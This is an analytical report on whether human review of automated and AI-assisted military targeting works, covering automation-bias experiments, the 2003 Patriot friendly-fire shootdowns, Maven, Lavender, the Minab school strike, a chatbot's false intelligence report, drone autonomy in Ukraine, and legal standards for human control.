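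In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings in which people used an interface to direct simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. They were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong and they only had to approve it. Sharkey concludes that this kind of control by consent is unacceptable. The result is a good reason to distrust approval as a safeguard, but the computer was recommending how to use missiles, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would approve an unlawful target.

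### Relying too much or too little on AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

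People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Reliance also depended on how difficult the image was and whether the adviser's description made it sound competent.

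These findings suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make soldiers trust it too much. They cannot establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people instead of following the same people through training. Their participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no crew, commander or risk of killing anyone.

People also deferred strongly to machines in several other experiments. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide whether to attack targets in a simulated drone mission, with advice from a robot. The advice was random, but people usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors with training in AI diagnose a set of cases with advice from a language model. Doctors given advice with deliberate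 errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent, while those given advice with no deliberate errors scored 85 per cent.

In a 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's image labels. Participants accepted more wrong labels when they had to correct the errors they found, which took more work. Paying them for good performance did not reliably help. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

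People can also trust a machine too little. In a 2025 fact-checking experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. The same people made less effort when the AI was confident. So a person can check less carefully because a machine is there and still make poor use of its advice.

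In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public medical scenarios to assess. Some participants had the help of a language model. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Under-reliance on the models was only part of the reason. Users often left out important details when they described the case, and the models mixed relevant suggestions with irrelevant ones, so users had to guess which to believe.

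The crew of the Vincennes are a military example of under-reliance, because they reported a descending attacker when their ship's data contradicted this. Telling them to trust the machine less would have been bad advice. To detect bias toward or against the machine, an evaluator has to count right and wrong recommendations separately, as in the table of review outcomes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

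During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

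The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched it. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification, received no reply and fired. The inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes for a different interval, from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

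Two identification systems could have prevented this, and both failed. Investigators concluded that the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to read it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

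The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did too little to teach them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation nevertheless found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

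*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The second shootdown began on 2 April, when interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

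Other accounts differ on some points. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes an order from the command centre to launch two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries had reported the same incoming missile, and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. Two matching reports are weak confirmation if the same interference can deceive both radars, though most people would find them reassuring. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley regards that as hindsight. A military spokeswoman later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

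Hawley traces much of the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly objects to confuse with enemy ones. Patriot worked in crowded airspace, but its automatic mode gave crews few ways to influence an engagement other than letting it run or stopping it.

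The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: poor electronic identification, weak information sharing between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the war. It added that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for each missile.

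With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate was dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500, but those two made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets it engaged. The other nine were missiles. A crew could truthfully be told that the system almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and still have about a one in five chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft when it fired. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but a crew trained to expect heavy missile attacks had little reason to think the risk was anywhere near that high. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that because the coalition controlled the skies, Patriot needed much stricter rules about when to fire if it could not tell aircraft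 from missiles.

### What an alert crew could have caught

The shootdowns are a standard example of automation bias, but several of the faults would have defeated an attentive and sceptical crew.

| What went wrong | Could an alert supervisor have caught it in time? |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's transponder did not reply | No: a broken transponder and an enemy look the same |
| The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes | Only by checking before the engagement |
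| The definition of a missile was too broad | Possibly, with knowledge of aircraft returning to base |
| The battery lacked the wider air picture | No, though a crew could have treated the gap as a reason for caution |
| The crew trusted the classification and fired early | Yes, by waiting or questioning it |
| Interference created a false missile track | Disputed between the Army board and Hawley |
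| Making the launchers ready caused a launch | Yes, by remembering the automatic mode |

Whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias depends on what evidence they had. They had the computer's label and the lack of a transponder reply. The computer had already used the lack of a reply in choosing the label, so the crew's check added little independent support, which they may not have realised. With so little evidence, firing at what seemed to be a missile aimed at them was reasonable by the standards of their training. The more serious bias was in the training itself, which had taught them to trust the classification.

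Hawley attributes the second launch to a loss of situation awareness about the machine. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the urgency of the moment. More scepticism about the false track might have saved the F/A-18, and remembering the order's effect would have saved it too.

Sharkey cites both shootdowns as examples of errors caused by having to veto quickly. Time pressure clearly contributed to the first. It explains less about the second, in which commanders had put the launchers on standby to give themselves more time. The order to make the launchers ready removed that protection.

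Neither shootdown surprised Hawley, who had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992 and describes them as accidents waiting to happen. A general who asked for his help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that the army had trusted the system naively, shortened training and emphasised rote drills. In his view, an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He has an interest in showing that his warning was right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training. The army later taught crews to question classifications, but Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

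### When a more reliable machine is safer

Making a machine more reliable leaves fewer errors to catch, but it may also leave a supervisor less able to catch them. The supervisor gets less practice, has more reason to trust the machine and, through the prevalence effect, misses a larger share of the errors that remain. Whether the whole arrangement is safer depends on both changes:

Errors that get through = machine's errors × share the supervisor misses

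Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its supervisor misses 20 per cent of them, so 10 get through. Engineers improve the machine, and the supervisor now misses 60 per cent. If the new machine makes 10 errors, 6 get through, which is better than before. If it makes 20, 12 get through, which is worse than before, even though the machine makes less than half as many errors. Because the share of missed errors has tripled, safety improves only if the machine's errors fall by more than two-thirds, to 16 or fewer. With fewer than 10 errors, the new machine is safer even if the supervisor catches none of them.

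Large improvements in reliability will therefore usually outweigh the harm to human supervision, while small ones may not. But a commander who trusts the better machine may use it for ten times as many targets, which can raise the total number of errors. The remaining errors may also be more serious than the old ones. A fault in shared software can affect every battery at once, whereas tired crews tend to make different mistakes at different times.

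The error rate also has to be measured in conditions like those in which the machine will operate. Patriot's automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks. In 2003 it operated among thousands of friendly flights, and its errors killed three airmen, even though the same error rate would have been excellent in a missile attack.

Removing the automation also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm because no more missiles came. Despite his criticisms, Hawley supports highly automatic operation against a mass missile attack, because a crew could not keep up if it had to approve each interception.

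## Human review of AI-generated targets in recent wars

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to judge a single track, but staff who use AI to plan attacks on ground targets may have to judge hundreds of recommendations. Armed forces have used such software in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, and officials in all three wars have said that people check its output. None of these forces has published figures on how well the checks work. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' anonymous sources, from officials defending their own operations, and from companies or campaigners with a stake in the outcome.

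These claims vary in reliability. Some are confirmed, because the officials responsible have acknowledged them publicly or physical evidence supports them. Others are reported, meaning that journalists attribute them to anonymous sources. The weakest are assertions by an interested party that has published no supporting data. Repetition does not make a claim more reliable. Many articles about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, for example, retell the same Bloomberg investigation.

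### How software produces a list of targets

A decision-support system for targeting typically works in four stages:

1. Detection. Software marks objects in images, such as a possible missile launcher, often with a score for how confident it is.
2. Fusion. It links each object to other information, such as intercepted calls, earlier images and a database entry that describes the site.
3. Recommendation. It ranks the candidates and may suggest an aircraft or missile for each.
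4. Review. Analysts check what the target is, other staff estimate the likely harm to civilians, lawyers advise, and a commander approves or rejects the attack.

US forces divide the review into vetting, which checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, and validation, which checks whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. If a file describes a school as a barracks and nobody has vetted it, reviewers can validate an attack on the school.

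A chain of reviewers gives much better protection than one reviewer only if the reviewers use different evidence. If three people each miss 30 per cent of errors, independently of one another, only 2.7 per cent of errors get past all three. If they all rely on the same wrong database entry, they will probably all miss the error.

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. Defense One (2026) traces it to Project Maven, which Google designed in the 2010s to help analysts search large amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and the US software company Palantir took over. Maven now has components for command and control, target intelligence and damage assessment, and includes a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic.

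### Maven and the 72-second average

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. According to her 2024 report, the corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. She also reports that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

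Twenty people working for an hour have 72,000 seconds between them. If they have to make 1,000 decisions in that hour, they have an average of 72 seconds for each, provided one person makes each decision and nobody does anything else. If three people have to work on every decision, each of them has an average of 24 seconds.

The 72-second figure was calculated from a target rate and a staff size; nobody timed the reviews. Individual reviews could have varied widely around this average. If staff dismissed 900 obviously unsuitable candidates in 30 seconds each, they would have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. The average also does not show how long a target stays in the system. If staff had 100 targets in progress at once and finished 1,000 an hour, each would take six minutes on average from start to finish, including only 72 seconds of staff work.

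Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the US reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour. This may be a garbled version of the corps's aim, which was for a thousand decisions. Many of those decisions would be to leave a target alone, so there would be fewer than a thousand strikes.

In 2024, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that one officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds a target instead of two minutes. The figures are the officer's own account of his speed, and they do not show how many bad recommendations he caught.

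Other measures of Maven's speed are even less informative about review. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a report in The New Yorker that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks shows how little the interface requires, but staff could spend a second or an hour thinking between them. Stanley (2026), in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the Pentagon, claimed that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Some of the saving may have come from replacing slow exchanges between headquarters, which would not reduce accuracy, and the rest from checking less. The testimony does not separate the two.

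### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call about Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Abraham, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army let officers treat Lavender's list almost like an order after checks on a sample of several hundred people suggested that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man.

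The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack would comply with the law and the military's own rules.

The claims about Lavender are disputed. Six people gave Abraham detailed accounts, which is much stronger evidence than a single account, but neither they nor the military have produced records of the reviews. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the error rate and the description of officers as a "rubber stamp", but it cites +972 for both, so it does not independently confirm them.

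If the figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would have taken one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At an error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and each strike could also kill people who were not on it.

The content of the check, as the officers describe it, is more worrying than its length. Confirming that a target is a man would reveal an error if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a civilian man who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone. An officer who spent three minutes on the same check would miss the same errors. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final confirmation if an analyst had already examined the intelligence thoroughly, as the military says its rules require.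 The officers and the military disagree most on whether anyone did that earlier work, and logs of who opened which evidence could settle it.

### AI and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces are confirmed to have used AI in planning attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process large amounts of information while people decided what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI gave an advantage in "targeting cycles". The more specific claim that Maven generated and prioritised targets rests on reporting by The Washington Post.

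US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Hehir writes that the US and Israel claimed to have struck 4,000 in four days. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff could have spent longer reviewing each one because they could work on many at once and prepare some long before the war. Nobody has published how many of the first day's targets Maven recommended, or when people last checked them.

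Congress has little information to judge Cooper's assurance. According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, even those leaders lacked a clear account of AI's role. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. He may well be right, but a person can approve a target without catching an error in its file.

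### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Bloomberg investigation put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Iranian authorities also gave a figure of 175, including 168 schoolgirls (*US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, Fakti.bg).

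The prosecutor's count is more credible than the figure of 175 because it is itemised, close to Bloomberg's, and lower than another Iranian figure even though Iran had reason to prefer a high one. It also lists 73 boys and 47 girls, which is incompatible with 168 dead schoolgirls.

The evidence that US missiles hit the school is strong. Fakti.bg reports that debris at the site carried traces of a US munition, and Bloomberg's sources say that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. President Trump had blamed Iran without giving evidence. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*.

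The reasons for the strike are less certain, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation and the details come from officials speaking anonymously. They describe several failures, which commentators often treat as rival explanations:

- Outdated data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
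- Human error and haste. The administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.
- Reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for the school.

These explanations are compatible. The outdated entry made the school look like a military target, and the review then failed to correct it. Haste and misplaced trust in Maven could both explain that failure. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting does not show that AI independently chose to attack a school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

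Palantir has an interest in that argument, but old data can cause a disaster without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after American planners mistook it for a military supply agency and their databases did not show where the embassy was. If the officials' account of Minab is right, Maven still contributed. Staff who believe that software checks the age of its data have less reason to check it themselves, and if they fail to check for that reason, they make an error of omission caused by automation bias.

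The review might have caught the error if someone had looked at a recent image or found the analyst's observation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times report that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that nobody has established whether it used an optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping that step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

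After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such tools could have caught the error at Minab if they had compared the database entry with recent images or had access to the separate system, but otherwise they might have confirmed it.

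The Pentagon began its investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. By mid-October, officials told Bloomberg the investigation had been nearly complete for months and Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by leaving the investigation open.

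A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The mission's findings are not binding. They concern the legality of the attacks and do not establish how much AI contributed.

### The September hearing and the Chinese ship

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September, with Minab as part of the context. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gives the subject as the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions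 made with AI. Their warning fits the experiments on automation bias, but the testimony was expert argument and did not measure how often military reviewers fail.

Two days later, CNN reported an error that people did catch. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four people told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air.

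According to *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report and circulated it.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, officials examined the report more closely shortly before the planned boarding and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted the closer look. If the command routinely rechecks intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked as intended, though late, but the next false report might get through if this one was caught only because one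 officer happened to be suspicious.

The second use of AI may have made the error harder to notice. Officials are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and in this one a chatbot's guess looked the same as a conclusion an analyst had worked out from the evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always neglected to question their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

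The story is unconfirmed and rests on CNN's anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the underlying intelligence responded to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. Three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate both this case and Minab, but their letter relies on the public reports, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

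The false report about the ship was also a single, extraordinary claim that risked a war with China, so senior people had every reason to examine it closely. The school at Minab, by contrast, was one of more than 1,000 targets struck in a day. It is much harder to give each target on such a long list the close attention that caught the false report.

### Jamming and operator losses in Ukraine

Critics of targeting in Gaza and Iran worry that people approve targets too quickly. Ukraine, by contrast, is under pressure to reduce human control, because keeping a person in control of each drone exposes operators to attack and gives the enemy a radio link to jam. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and Ukrainian frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov,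 has said that the country needs to remove drone operators from the battlefield. In the near term, he wants them to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and he ultimately wants full autonomy.

Operators moved to safety can still exercise judgment, since a person in Kyiv can look at the same video as a person in a trench. But the drone still needs a radio link near the front, which jamming can cut. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link one kilometre from the vehicle its operator chose has 50 seconds left to fly. It will probably miss unless it has terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight and can keep it following that vehicle.

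When a person has selected a vehicle as the target and the link fails 50 seconds before impact, nobody can call the drone off if a child walks up to the vehicle in that time. If jamming cuts the link five kilometres out, before the operator has found a target, the drone has to turn back or choose one itself. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to let drones select targets, but they can avoid doing so. Both sides also fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can break.

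Fedorov's goal is publicly documented, but the figure for operator losses comes from one brigade and was reported in an opinion article. According to the same article, full autonomy is still rare, and most autonomous functions help drones navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or complete the last part of an attack. The war in Ukraine therefore provides good evidence of why an army would want weapons that select their own targets, but little evidence of how accurately they would do so.

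### The records that would show whether review works

Outsiders learn about failures of review mainly when the harm is too great to hide. The error at Minab became known because the missiles hit a school full of children. If another missile that day destroyed an empty warehouse wrongly listed in the database as an arms depot, the owner may be the only person who knows. One known error among more than 1,000 targets therefore does not mean that the error rate was 0.1 per cent. The ship case became known because someone caught the mistake in time, so it has the opposite bias.

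To judge a system of review, an investigator would need four figures: the time people spent on each item, the share they rejected, the number of errors they caught and the number they let through. Armies could record the first two easily, but those can look identical in a unit that checks well and one that does not check at all. In this invented example, each unit reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

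| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per item | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Recommendations rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 4 |
| Errors passed | 10 | 46 |

Unit B would have done as well by rejecting 8 per cent of the recommendations at random. A commander who saw only the first two rows could not tell the units apart.

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because nobody knows about an error that everyone has missed. A second team with more time and separate sources can estimate how common such errors are by rechecking a random sample of approved targets. The sample has to be large. If 1 per cent of approved targets are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, while a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance. If the second team's sources are not separate, it may miss the same errors, making the original review look more accurate than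 it is.

In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions that lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its safeguards for civilians. The Pentagon may be unable to answer some of them. According to Hehir, when it was asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Unless a military records which targets came from software, it cannot work out how many of the software's errors its reviewers caught.

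## What "human control" requires in law and policy

Officials who say that people control the use of force may mean any of several standards. Campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control", while US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The law of armed conflict uses neither phrase, but it requires attackers to take precautions and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

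A hypothetical mission shows how the standards differ. A commander sends twenty armed drones to destroy enemy armoured vehicles in an area four kilometres square over the next hour. The drones are autonomous weapons under control by exception, because the software picks the vehicles and one supervisor watches the video and can call off any drone.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper that criticised the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons and called for such control over every individual attack. The group is named after an article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, which obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 later explained that it found it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, or for a person to press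 a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, which is the case the word "meaningful" is there to exclude.

In 2016 the group listed what such control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place where it will operate, and must be able to judge and intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

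Article 36 applies its standard to attacks, and an attack may include several targets. The drone mission could count as one attack lasting an hour or as twenty separate ones. The group warned against stretching the idea of a single attack until one decision covers many uses of force across a wide area, but it gave no limit in kilometres or minutes.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

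- Tracking. The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing. At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own.

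The drones would fail the tracking condition if they attacked a tank whose crew had climbed out to surrender, because the software would not be responding to the commander's strong reason to spare the crew. The mission would fail the tracing condition if the commander did not know that the software sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks, and nobody else in the chain both knew this and accepted responsibility. Neither condition requires a person to approve each target, and approving every target without understanding the system would not satisfy them.

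This account explains why pressing a button is not enough for human control, but it is hard to turn into a test. Tracking concerns how the system would behave in every relevant situation, and engineers can test only some of them. Tracing can also identify a responsible person who was nowhere near the attack and had no chance to stop it.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey is much more concerned with the person at the screen. He adapted five levels of control from research on supervision:

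| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person deliberates about each |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
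| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

He bases his verdicts on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Someone thinking automatically resolves ambiguities without noticing them and invents intentions, so people loading muckrakes onto a truck may seem to be loading rifles. Automatic thinkers also ignore missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle may look hostile to someone who has not seen the wolf that is after his goats. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but stress and hurry disrupt it.

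Sharkey therefore requires the commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area when a specific attack begins, and to be able to notice what has changed since it was planned. That person must also think actively about the attack, have enough time to consider the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to stop the attack. The drone mission is at level 4, and one person watching twenty drones would struggle to meet these conditions.

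The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less firm than Sharkey's verdicts suggest. He warns that people may simply accept the top entry on a ranked list. Someone at level 3 with ten minutes and a separate source of evidence could check a target better than someone at level 2 with fifty entries to get through. Some of his conditions would also exclude much older weapons. An artillery crew firing beyond the horizon rarely has full awareness of the target area and cannot recall a shell. His verdict on level 4 would rule out automatic defence against missiles, where waiting for approval may lead to deaths.

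### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates to November 2012. The current public version dates from January 2023. According to a Department of War release, it requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

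The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, the US government wrote that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. It also distinguished judgment from control, arguing that an operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex exercises little or no judgment. Article 36 agrees on this point but disagrees about what follows, because the US government argued that people can also exercise judgment in advance, through how they design and programme a weapon.

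The directive could therefore allow the drone mission without approval of each vehicle. The commander would have to judge beforehand that the drones suited the task and the area, and the weapon would need to have passed the senior reviews for autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires the weapon to finish engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

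The rule is stricter for a semi-autonomous drone. If jamming cuts its link, it may not choose a target that an operator had not already selected. But an operator may select a group, and the directive does not specify how narrowly that group must be defined. A commander might describe every armoured vehicle in the square as one group, though on that reading very few weapons would count as autonomous.

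The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the supervisor's display, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. It does not require evidence independent of the machine. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and noted that it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it.

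### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the legal duties that matter most to a supervisor. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the US government accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the main rules as binding on every state.

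Many governments define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, considering humanitarian and military needs. Verification can therefore take days for a building but seconds for an incoming missile. Commanders are judged on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained, so an honest mistake is not necessarily a violation.

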